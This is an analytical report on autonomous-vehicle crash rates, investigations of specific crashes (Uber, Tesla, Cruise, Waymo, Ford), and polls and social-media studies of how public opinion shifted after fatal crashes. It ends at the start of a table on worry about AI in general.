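Three crashes are too few to show whether the Robotaxi is safer than a human driver. A 95% confidence interval around three events in 800,000 miles runs from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles, so the data fit a Robotaxi that is five times as safe as a human driver and also one that is almost three times as dangerous. The public mostly gets crash counts without the miles driven. In November 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relayed a count of eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's newer driverless service, which can't be turned into a rate without the mileage.

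### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo is the only large operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so it is the only one whose safety outsiders can measure with much confidence. Waymo (2025) summarises the later of two comparisons that its own researchers published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. That comparison covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Regardless of who was at fault, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers over the same distance.

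The researchers tried to avoid the mistakes in the Tesla comparison. They counted only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. They took human crash rates from police records for passenger cars on surface streets in the same cities, then adjusted them to reflect the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

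Waymo has since extended the same kind of comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Based on its figures, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance, while its cars had three. The reduction for injuries of any severity was 82%. Waymo compiles these running totals itself, but it lists the federal report numbers so that others can check them.

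Outside researchers did something close to that in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind the 68% figure. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as Waymo's number. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

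Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers. This runs counter to a common suspicion that robotaxis avoid hitting people by braking so abruptly that other drivers run into them. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a NHTSA analysis of 1,493 crashes, found that the automated vehicle was the one struck in 97% of rear-end collisions and was standing still in about 60% of crashes with the software on. The 97% figure is high because automated vehicles rarely rear-end others.

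Critics of Waymo's numbers mostly question how broadly they apply. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats studies of incident rates per mile as stronger evidence than lists of incidents, but notes that the results still depend on the human benchmark, the place and the driving conditions. Matthew Raifman, who built the Berkeley dashboard, told the Los Angeles Times that driverless cars were probably much safer than people in most conditions, "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". Until recently, those areas had mild weather and included few freeways.

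About half of driverless crashes happen with nobody in the car, which reduces injuries regardless of how well the car drives. Jang found an injury in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers, and attributed about two-fifths of that gap to empty cars. Empty cars make crashes less harmful on average, but they cannot explain why Waymo has fewer police-reportable crashes.

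Safety comparisons also depend on which human drivers are used as the standard. The group Impact NYC claimed in 2026 that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a much higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. In the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, Miller calls the claim simply wrong. Professional drivers are still a reasonable standard for a taxi service, and a harder one to beat than an average that includes drunk drivers.

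Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, the safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. That wait is much shorter now that Waymo has ten times as many riders, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. The Los Angeles Times describes two such crashes, in San Francisco and Arizona, during the period in which Waymo drove 271 million miles, and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either.

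At the national average of roughly one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have been in crashes that killed about 3.4 people over that distance. The difference between two deaths and 3.4 is too small to show which rate is lower, since a 95% interval around two deaths runs from below a tenth of the average rate to about twice the average. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, the journalist David Zipper (2026) answers "We Don't Know". That is fair for deaths, and for the industry as a whole, since the other companies don't publish the data outsiders would need to judge. It is too sceptical for injuries in Waymo's established cities, where an insurers' institute and the company got nearly the same result using different methods.

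### Five cases and who failed in them

Crash rates are weak evidence of responsibility. The best sources on that are investigators, above all the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that determines the probable cause of accidents but cannot fine or prosecute anyone.

Joshua Brown died in Florida on 7 May 2016 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a truck that had turned left across his path. The death became public on 30 June, when NHTSA disclosed that it was investigating. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic, and the car neither braked nor warned him. In 2017 the NTSB found that the main causes were the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The board also faulted Tesla's design,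 which let drivers ignore the road for long stretches and use the system on roads it was not made for. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its design did not account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking when its own software was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause, listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, and criticised Arizona's weak oversight.

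In *Uber's Fatal Crash*, a commentary written just after the event, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith called the death "uncomfortably soon" because automated cars had driven far fewer miles than human drivers do, on average, per death.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

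Cruise's handling of the crash did the company more damage than the crash itself. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings with officials, staff played a video over a poor internet connection and did not describe what it showed. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December. The case is stronger evidence that AI companies hide bad news than that AI cannot drive.

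The case also bears on the crash records themselves. Everything in NHTSA's list starts as a company's own account of its own crash.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. The district had continued to report passes after an earlier software update, and Waymo recalled its software that month. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

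Nobody sat at the wheel, which suggests the machine failed, but human error is hard to rule out because Waymo also employs remote staff, including some in the Philippines, according to a summary of a Senate hearing by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026). The school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo had declined. The cars hit no children when they passed the buses, so the federal crash order did not require a report, and the evidence came from cameras on the buses.

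Ford's BlueCruise is a driver-assistance system that lets people take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. On 24 February 2024, a Ford using it hit a stopped car on an interstate in San Antonio and killed the stopped car's driver. Eight days later, another Ford hit a stopped car in Philadelphia and killed two people. Both crashes happened at highway speed in the dark. NHTSA's engineers later explained that Ford had programmed the system to disregard stationary objects at 62 miles per hour and above, to avoid braking for false alarms.

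The drivers should have been watching the road, and prosecutors charged the one in Philadelphia with homicide while driving under the influence. But Ford had sold a hands-free system for highways that would not reliably brake for a stopped car at highway speed. When the NTSB released its findings in 2026, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said they highlighted "the urgent need for stronger safety standards and better oversight".

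Only two of the five cases, Cruise and Waymo, involved cars with no one in the driver's seat. In the other three, a person was supposed to be watching, but the company had given that person reasons, or at least opportunities, to stop watching.

### Blame without evidence

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The cluster made many people think of AI. That month, the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

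AI may still have contributed indirectly. It has recently succeeded at finding software flaws, so organisations are rushing to install fixes, and rushed fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. An incident database editor would have to decide whether a failed fix by people counts as an AI incident if AI found the flaw.

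## Opinion before and after fatal crashes

Most people learn about the failures of self-driving cars from the news, and mostly when somebody dies. If pollsters happen to have asked about the cars shortly before a death, they can ask again afterwards and see how far the answers have moved. But researchers can't randomly assign who hears about a crash, so even in a large before-and-after study, anything else that happened between the two polls could also explain the change.

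Most of the research concerns two deaths. Joshua Brown's death in a Tesla became public on 30 June 2016, and an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018. Five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla with Autopilot on hit a highway median near Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Polls from April 2018 therefore measure the response to both 2018 crashes.

### How far opinion moved

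Brown's death seems to have changed opinion very little. According to Fortune, the consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July 2016 and compared their answers with those from a similar survey six weeks earlier. Awareness of self-driving technology had risen from 71–76% to 81–85%, but interest in it had fallen by only about three points. Surveys of that size can easily differ that much by chance, so interest may not have fallen at all. Two weeks after the news, respondents still trusted Silicon Valley companies such as Tesla more than traditional carmakers to supply the technology.

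Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 1,500 people in the US, Germany and China and compared the results with those of an August 2015 survey. The share willing to try a fully self-driving car fell slightly in the US and Germany, to 48% and 41%, and rose in China from 75% to 81%. Because the sample in each country was small, none of these changes is much larger than sampling error.

The 2018 crashes had a clearer effect. In AAA's polls, the share of US drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Among millennials it rose from 49% to 64%, the largest increase of any generation. The April poll covered just over 1,000 adults. If the December poll was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is around four points, so the ten-point rise was almost certainly not due to chance.

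But the rise looks less dramatic next to AAA's earlier survey. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 78% of drivers had been afraid in early 2017. Fear fell by 15 points in a year without a comparable shock, then rose by 10 after two deaths in one week. Whatever reassured drivers during 2017 therefore had a larger effect than the crashes, and fear remained below its early 2017 level.

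A second pair of polls had better timing and larger samples. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compared 2,201 adults polled in mid-January with 2,202 polled between 29 March and 1 April. The share who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% to 50%, while the share who thought them safer fell from 33% to 27%. Because the "safer" group shrank by only six points, most of the 14-point growth in the "less safe" group must have come from people who in January had been undecided or had seen no difference.

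Only 60% of adults in the second poll had seen, read or heard anything about the Uber crash, and 40% had heard about the Tesla crash. If the whole 14-point shift came from the 60%, opinion in that group moved by roughly 23 points, so a national average can understate a crash's effect on the people who notice it.

In May 2017, 54% of US adults were already at least somewhat worried about the development of driverless vehicles, and 56% would not have wanted to ride in one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*.

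The difference between the 2016 and 2018 survey results may reflect who was killed. Brown had bought his car and was supposed to be watching the road, whereas Herzberg was a pedestrian who had not agreed to the risk, and research on risk perception predicts a stronger reaction to an involuntary risk. The surveys can't confirm this explanation because they asked different things. AlixPartners asked about interest, AAA about fear of riding and Morning Consult about safety compared with human drivers. A fatal crash bears most directly on safety, so answers to a safety question would probably have changed more than answers to a question about interest, even if people had reacted to both deaths in the same way.

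### How long it lasted

Two polls several months apart cannot show when a reaction began or ended. Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Failure*, could date the reaction much more closely because their online survey was already running when Herzberg died. They had designed it to study how Americans saw automated vehicles from the position of pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. It opened about two weeks before the crash and closed on 30 April, with 1,409 responses.

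People surveyed the week before the crash should differ little from those surveyed the week after, except in the news available to them. This makes the comparison stronger than one between separate polls, though it is still not an experiment. People who respond late to a survey may differ from those who respond early, and news of a death may change who responds.

General impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety all dropped significantly after the crash. The first three returned to their earlier levels after about a month, but perceived safety had not recovered when the survey closed, six weeks after the crash. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a good safety record can restore people's acceptance of a self-driving taxi while they remain more afraid of it. However, the evidence for recovery comes only from the last two weeks or so of the survey, which ended too early to show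 whether or when perceived safety recovered.

AAA conducted its second poll in April, when the reaction was at its height or just starting to fade, so the ten-point rise probably reflects how people felt that month more than how they felt for the rest of the year.

The tone of online comments followed a similar course. *YouTube AV 50K* (2018) used a Google language tool to score comments on videos about self-driving cars, on a scale from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The scores peaked in February 2018, dropped sharply in March and had risen again by the time the study came out in July. Some of the drop may have been a return to normal, since scores usually fall after a peak.

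A Swiss project had an even better design for measuring how long a change in opinion lasts, though not for measuring the initial shock. For *Die Linie 12 im öffentlichen Meinungsbild*, Wicki and Bernauer (2018) invited 8,000 residents of three small municipalities near the German border to take a survey. One of the three, Neuhausen am Rheinfall, was about to get a self-driving bus, and the other two served as a comparison. The researchers planned to survey the same people again six months and a year after the bus began running, so that changes in opinion could not come from changes in who answered, except when people dropped out.

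The first round ran from 27 February to 28 April 2018 and produced 1,408 complete responses, a 17.6% response rate. The Uber crash happened in the middle of this period, but most of the answers had already come in, and Wicki and Bernauer concluded that the crash could have influenced only a few respondents. In this round, residents worried most about hackers and misuse of the software, and least about the safety and reliability of the system.

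In *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicle Accidents on Public Sentiment*, Sauvayre, Gable and colleagues (2024) cite Wicki's later study of accidents as showing that the damage to public opinion is temporary. They disagree because their own analysis of ten years of tweets points to a lasting decline.

### Ten years of tweets

Social media lets researchers collect many posts written before an unexpected crash. In *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021) analysed 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the March 2018 crashes. The negative share of tweets about "self-driving" or "autonomous" technology rose from 14% to 46%.

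A 32-point change is more than twice what Morning Consult found in the same weeks, but tweets and polls measure different things. Automatic tools score the words in a tweet. "A self-driving car has killed a woman in Arizona" will usually count as negative because it contains a negative word, even if the person who wrote it was only passing on the news and would happily ride in such a car. The average tone of the tweets, which reflects how strongly negative or positive each one is, fell by only 11%. That suggests many of the newly negative tweets were mild.

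Sauvayre's team avoided a short window by collecting 6.77 million English-language tweets about autonomous vehicles from January 2012 to December 2021. They removed duplicates, bots and posts containing links, and kept only tweets with at least one word from a list of emotional or evaluative terms. Two people labelled about 1,200 of the remaining tweets as negative, neutral or positive, and the team used these to train a language model. Of the other 507,873 tweets, the model classed 41% as negative, 33% as positive and 27% as neutral.

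They then used an algorithm to find when the level of sentiment shifted, and it split the decade at 23 June 2016. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.046 before that date and −0.121 after it. Sauvayre and colleagues attribute the drop to Brown's death, say that Herzberg's death made it worse, and describe the effect as persistent.

The algorithm dates the break a week before the news of Brown's death came out, too early for the crash to have caused it. That date may be a week off, in which case the crash could still be responsible. But an algorithm that detects jumps will also report one in a series that is declining gradually, because it has to divide the series somewhere.

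Sentiment seems to have been falling. The team reports an average of 0.124 for the earliest tweets, 0.024 after Google announced in May 2014 that it would put 200 self-driving cars on the roads, −0.062 after the Tesla death and −0.147 after the Uber one. The three drops are 0.100, 0.086 and 0.085. The largest followed Google's announcement, two years before the news of the Tesla death. The paper describes the second drop as a 358% decline, but that percentage is large only because the starting value was close to zero.

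The model also mislabelled about three tweets in ten (its accuracy and F1 score were both 0.69). The researchers regard these errors as noise that a large dataset will even out. This is true only if the errors were equally common, and leaned the same way, before and after 2016. If the model tended to label any mention of a death as negative, it would have made more of these errors after the fatal crashes, when there were more deaths to tweet about.

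Excluding tweets that had no emotional words causes a related problem. The 509,000 tweets that remained were about 7.5% of those collected, and the tone of the rest is unknown. The filter would probably have removed a neutral post about a service opening in Phoenix, but it would have kept one calling a crash horrifying.

The people tweeting also changed. The dataset contains roughly 2,100 tweets a month before the break and 5,900 a month after it, from users who wrote fewer than two each on average. In 2012 the people tweeting about self-driving cars were probably enthusiasts. By 2018 the subject had reached people who had never liked the idea, so average sentiment could have fallen even if no individual had changed their mind. A study that doesn't follow the same users cannot rule out this selection effect.

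The difference between the two periods is small. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001, but with half a million tweets almost any difference would produce one. Their test statistic implies that a random tweet from the earlier period would be more positive than a random tweet from the later period about 55% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The tone of emotional tweets about self-driving cars probably got worse over the decade, and the fatal crashes probably contributed. This does not show that two deaths turned opinion against the cars permanently, and the surveys that tracked people's answers over weeks suggest they did not.

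The same study's observation about minor accidents is more modest and easier to accept. Eleven minor accidents in November 2015 and a Google car's collision with a bus in February 2016 attracted less attention on Twitter than the deaths that major newspapers covered, and sentiment did not shift as it did after those deaths. An accident can have signal value without killing anyone, but only if people hear about it, and they mostly didn't hear about the minor ones. The algorithm also picked out only the biggest changes, so it may have missed small dips in sentiment.

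### Whom people blamed

Uber had been testing autonomous cars in Pittsburgh since 2016, and several other companies had followed. In early 2019 the cycling group Bike Pittsburgh asked people whether Herzberg's death had changed their opinion about sharing the road with autonomous vehicles. According to the group's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019), about 60% of the 795 respondents reported no change, 37% said their opinion had become more negative, and nearly 3% said more positive.

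The written comments were mostly hostile to Uber and fairly forgiving of the technology. Some respondents thought the company had blamed the victim, and several accused it of darkening the crash video to make her seem harder to see. One wrote that the death had not affected their view of sharing the road but had changed their view of "how the AV companies operate, share data, and make decisions that affect the public".

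The respondents were not typical of the public. Bike Pittsburgh recruited them through its website, its email list and news articles, nearly half were members, and more than half said they were extremely or mostly familiar with the technology. People also don't reliably report how their own opinions have changed. The answers to the group's standard question about safety on the road were slightly more favorable to autonomous vehicles than in its 2017 survey of 1,119 people, and about 70% still approved of Pittsburgh as a testing ground. If the death really had worsened the opinion of more than a third of respondents, something else must have improved opinion by at least as much, unless the two surveys attracted different people.

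Twitter users in 2018 seem to have blamed self-driving technology in general more than Uber. In the tweets that Penmetsa and colleagues studied, the negative share for "Uber" rose from 19% to 30%, a third of the increase for self-driving technology. This looks like the reverse of the Pittsburgh result, but much of the difference between the two increases must come from what people normally tweet about. Millions of people used Uber for rides, and their complaints and thanks would have diluted the tweets about the crash, whereas tweets about self-driving technology in March 2018 would mostly have been about the deaths.

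The difference between the two groups may also be real. People in Pittsburgh could see cars from Uber's rival Argo AI on the same streets, so they had a reason to tell the companies apart. Most Americans had never seen any of the cars. Amitai Bin-Nun of Securing America's Future Energy, a group that supported self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that the public often "just lumped together" Uber's test car and Tesla's driver assistance.

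Chinese data suggest that a crash can also hurt opinion of rival brands. Jing and colleagues collected comments from TikTok and Weibo before and after the crash of a car made by the Chinese company NIO in August 2021. The share of negative comments rose from 29% to 47%, and the share of positive comments about Tesla, which was not involved, fell from 32% to 23%. Othman (2022) describes these results in *Public attitude towards autonomous vehicles before and after crashes* and takes them as evidence that any crash harms every brand. The data do show spillover between similar products from different companies. Over a short period, though, some of the fall in positive comments could come from people mentioning Tesla while discussing NIO's crash, without thinking any less of Tesla.

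### What people knew beforehand

Othman also surveyed 5,880 Americans between February and June 2022. Respondents rated their interest in, trust in and concern about autonomous vehicles on five-point scales, read about nine accidents, some of them fatal, and then gave the same ratings again. The survey compared opinion before and after reading about accidents, not before and after a real event. Trust fell from 3.22 to 2.91, interest fell from 3.19 to 2.89, and concern rose from 3.54 to 3.78.

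All respondents read about the same accidents, so the survey had no comparison group that read about something else, such as nine crashes caused by human drivers. Respondents also answered the same question before and after reading about the accidents, so they could have guessed what the researcher expected. The survey is better evidence of who reacts most strongly than of how strongly people would react to a real crash. Trust fell most among people over 60, from 3.00 to 2.53, and slightly more among women than among men.

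Prior knowledge made a larger difference:

| Knowledge of autonomous vehicles before the survey | Trust, before and after | Concern, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Strong background | 3.78 → 3.63 | 3.32 → 3.58 |
| Some knowledge | 3.07 → 2.72 | 3.53 → 3.72 |
| Had never heard of them | 2.85 → 2.31 | 3.86 → 4.18 |

People who knew the most about self-driving cars lost 0.15 points of trust, while those who had never heard of them lost 0.54. Othman reports that the smaller change was not statistically significant, which is surprising for a group of about 1,400. People who already knew about accidents involving the cars also lost less trust than those who did not. This fits the idea that accidents reduce trust by giving people new information, since someone who has already heard about a crash learns less from hearing about it again.

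Othman concludes that educating the public would protect trust in the technology, but concern rose more among the best informed (0.26) than among people with only some knowledge (0.19). Respondents with education beyond a master's degree showed the largest drop in opinion of any educational group and ended up the most pessimistic. People with a strong background presumably learned about the technology because they liked it, so their steadier trust may come more from enthusiasm than from what they learned.

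Othman claims more broadly that fatal crashes explain much of the change in opinion from year to year. In an earlier paper, he found that deaths involving autonomous vehicles and the percentage of Americans afraid of the cars rose together from 2016 to 2019, but that comparison has only four data points. He also uses the 2016 crash to explain why 40% of people were interested in the cars in a 2014 survey but only 10% were in a 2017 replication. But AlixPartners measured a three-point fall in interest within weeks of the crash, when it was fresh in people's minds. The crash is therefore unlikely to account for a 30-point gap, and differences between the two samples are a more likely explanation.

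### Cruise, Waymo and the quieter years

Comparable studies of the Cruise crash in October 2023 are hard to find. Because the worst of the scandal concerned what Cruise told regulators, polls from before and after the crash might have shown whether people punish a company more for hiding a failure than for the failure itself. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes an industry still dealing with the aftermath months later, but it covers engineering and management and does not measure public opinion.

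Waymo has had a series of bad news stories since 2025, though none like Herzberg's death. Its cars passed stopped school buses, and in 2026 one hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, as Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes. A brand tracker gives a rough idea of the response. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while their readiness to choose the brand grew more quickly than before.

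Both changes could easily happen at once. Waymo opened in many new cities in 2026, giving more people a practical reason to consider it, including some who had read about the school buses and liked the company less. The tracker data cannot show whether a particular incident caused either change, but they do suggest that results depend on what pollsters ask. A question about riding, like AAA's, might show the public growing more favorable to robotaxis in the same months that a question about the company shows the opposite.

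*Recent Surge in Public Interest in Transportation* (2024) analysed Weibo posts about Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in China, but had no fatal crash to study. Opinion was divided, and interest grew over time in places that did not yet have the service. Users often compared Baidu with Tesla and Waymo. People who already group the companies together are likely to think worse of the others after one company's crash, as they seem to have done with NIO and Tesla. The study covered less than the three months usual in such work, which is too short to show a trend.

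News coverage has also changed, at least in Europe. *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis* (Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann, 2026) found 2,921 articles about autonomous vehicles in widely read online outlets across all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025, about nine in every 100,000 that the outlets published. Coverage peaked at 53 articles on 11 October 2024, when Elon Musk presented Tesla's Cybercab, against a daily average of fewer than five. The other main peaks came with events such as the launch of Tesla's Robotaxi service and the partnership between Stellantis, Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn.

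Most of this coverage was neutral in tone. Positive coverage rose with product launches and partnerships, and negative coverage with safety controversies, official investigations and protests by residents. So Europeans who followed the news in those two years read far more about companies' plans than about people being hurt. If crashes affect public opinion through news coverage, opinion in Europe should have been fairly calm, but Damjanovski and colleagues counted articles and did not survey readers.

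### What the studies did not ask

In 2018 polls, the share of Americans with a negative view of self-driving cars rose by 10 to 14 points in the weeks after the two crashes. The best-timed survey suggests that trust and acceptance recovered within about a month, while the sense of safety took longer. Pollsters asked about self-driving cars in general, so the effect extended beyond Uber.

None of these polls asked about AI, so they cannot show whether anyone drew a conclusion about more than cars.

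The closest thing to evidence is the wording of the tweets. Sauvayre's team found that "artificial intelligence" and "robot" were among the words characteristic of tweets about autonomous vehicles after June 2016 but not before, so at least some people had begun to talk about the cars as AI. But people were talking more about artificial intelligence in every context in those years, and someone who uses the term in a tweet about Tesla doesn't necessarily fear a system that doesn't exist yet.

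The Pittsburgh comments are mostly about how a technology company behaved, and people could draw the same lesson about companies building general AI. One respondent complained that safety had taken "a back seat to rapid development", a criticism people also make of AI laboratories. Bike Pittsburgh did not ask its members about AI laboratories, so it is unknown whether any of them made the connection.

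An effect on opinion of AI in general would also be hard to detect. Suppose a fifth of the 14-point shift in 2018 had carried over, raising the share of Americans worried about AI by almost three points. Two polls of 2,200 people each would miss that change about half the time, because the margin of error on the difference between them is about three points. Pollsters would need around 5,000 people in each poll for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. They would also need to have asked the same question shortly before the crash, which would require repeating it regularly because nobody knows when a crash will happen.

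## Long-run polls on driverless cars and on AI in general

Few pollsters have repeated a question often enough to detect a change of that size. AAA comes closest for cars, having asked US drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving one. Long-run comparable data on AI in general is rare, according to the statistics website Our World in Data. Pew Research Center started its main series on AI only in 2021, five years after Joshua Brown's death and three after Elaine Herzberg's, so that series cannot show whether either death made Americans more worried about AI.

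### Fear of riding in a self-driving car

| AAA survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | – | – |
| Early 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | – | – |
| Early 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| 2022 | 55% | – | – |
| 2023 | 68% | about 25% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | about 25% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

*75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet, 2016) reported that 81% of women and 67% of men were afraid in AAA's first survey. The overall share was 78% a year later, but this was not a real increase, and AAA described opinion as unchanged (Fortune, 2017).

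The 2018 jump in fear lasted longer in this series than the month that trust took to recover in the study by Tapiro and colleagues. About a year after the two crashes, 71% of drivers were still afraid, which is within sampling error of the April 2018 figure. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports that AAA blamed recent high-profile accidents. But the 63% from December 2017 is unusually low among the five readings from 2016 to 2019. If drivers happened to be unusually relaxed at the time of that poll, some of the rise afterwards was a return to normal.

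AAA's polls don't show that drivers have become calmer about self-driving cars, even though the share who were afraid fell from 78% in early 2017 to 61% in 2025. Trust also fell, from 19% in 2017 (Automotive Fleet, *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars*) to 13% in 2025 (KQAK, *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*). Only the "unsure" group grew, from 4% to 26%. People rarely become that much less certain about a product as it becomes more common, so AAA probably changed how it offered the "unsure" answer. If interviewers in 2017 recorded that answer only when a driver volunteered it, many unsure drivers would have been counted as afraid.

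One way around the problem is to leave out drivers who were unsure. Among those who took a side, 80% were afraid in early 2017, 88% in 2023 and 82% in 2025, so fear was about as common in 2025 as it had been eight years earlier. This correction is rough, since drivers who chose "unsure" in 2025 might have split differently if pushed, but it suggests that the uncorrected figures can't safely be compared across distant years. Comparing neighbouring years is safer.

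Fear rose from 55% to 68% between 2022 and 2023, a larger jump than in 2018, and no single death explains it. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* discusses the increase mainly in connection with Tesla and official investigations of fatal crashes. Fear then fell by seven points in two years, and trust recovered slightly, from 9% to 13%, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

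It is also unclear which cars drivers had in mind. In the 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive a car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*.

### More people expect the cars, but no more want one

*More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) compares Gallup polls that asked Americans the same questions in 2018 and October 2025. The share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, but the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%. Confidence in their safety fell. The share who thought the roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% to 13%, and the share who favored all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%. The share who preferred all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%.

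The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) also found that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars. Over the same period, they came to prefer driver assistance, trusted it more and thought it safer. They also became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. The findings come from an annual survey with a random sample of US households and the same questions about automation since 2019. It included only licensed drivers who knew at least something about automated vehicles.

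Gallup and the AAA Foundation, both using unchanged questions, measured a decline over roughly the same years, which makes it harder to believe that AAA's falling "afraid" figure reflects growing confidence. Most of Waymo's growth falls inside this period, and its good injury record in its established cities doesn't seem to have persuaded the country.

YouGov's surveys of US citizens cover a shorter period but include more questions. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), from March of that year, 70% were very or somewhat worried about the use of driverless cars, compared with 69% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), from May. Each survey had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so most of the changes between them are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The clearest change is again in expectations, with the share who thought driverless cars would definitely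 or probably become widespread rising from 46% to 54%.

YouGov also asked in 2026 whether a driverless car or a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in. Respondents chose the average person by 65% to 7%. When the alternative was their own driving, 72% chose themselves and 8% chose the driverless car. Drivers' opinion of their own skill may be part of the reason, because a car that drives better than average is no improvement to people who believe they do too. In AAA's survey from late 2017, 73% of drivers rated themselves better than average, according to Fortune (2018).

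Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, the largest recent sample. It found that 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. Only 5% had ever ridden in one.

### Eight countries

Americans are about as uncomfortable with riding in self-driving cars as people in most of the other countries covered by YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026). Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026) prints the full results on riding in one. The share who would feel very or fairly uncomfortable was 73% in Britain, 65% in Germany, 64% in France, 63% in the US and 61% in both Spain and Italy. It was lower in Singapore (44%) and Poland (41%), where almost as many people would be comfortable.

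British opinion seems not to have changed. In an earlier YouGov poll, taken while the press was reporting accidents involving Autopilot, 73% of Britons also said they would be uncomfortable as passengers. That poll used a different YouGov service, so the exact match is partly coincidence.

Unease about driverless cars was widespread well before chatbots became popular. The 2021 World Risk Poll, commissioned by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, surveyed 125,000 people in 121 countries. BusinessLIVE (2022) reported that in every country, more people would feel unsafe than safe in a car without a human driver.

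### Worry about AI in general

Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. YouGov has asked several times about a quite different worry, how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Pew: more excited than concerned | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
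|---|---|---|---|
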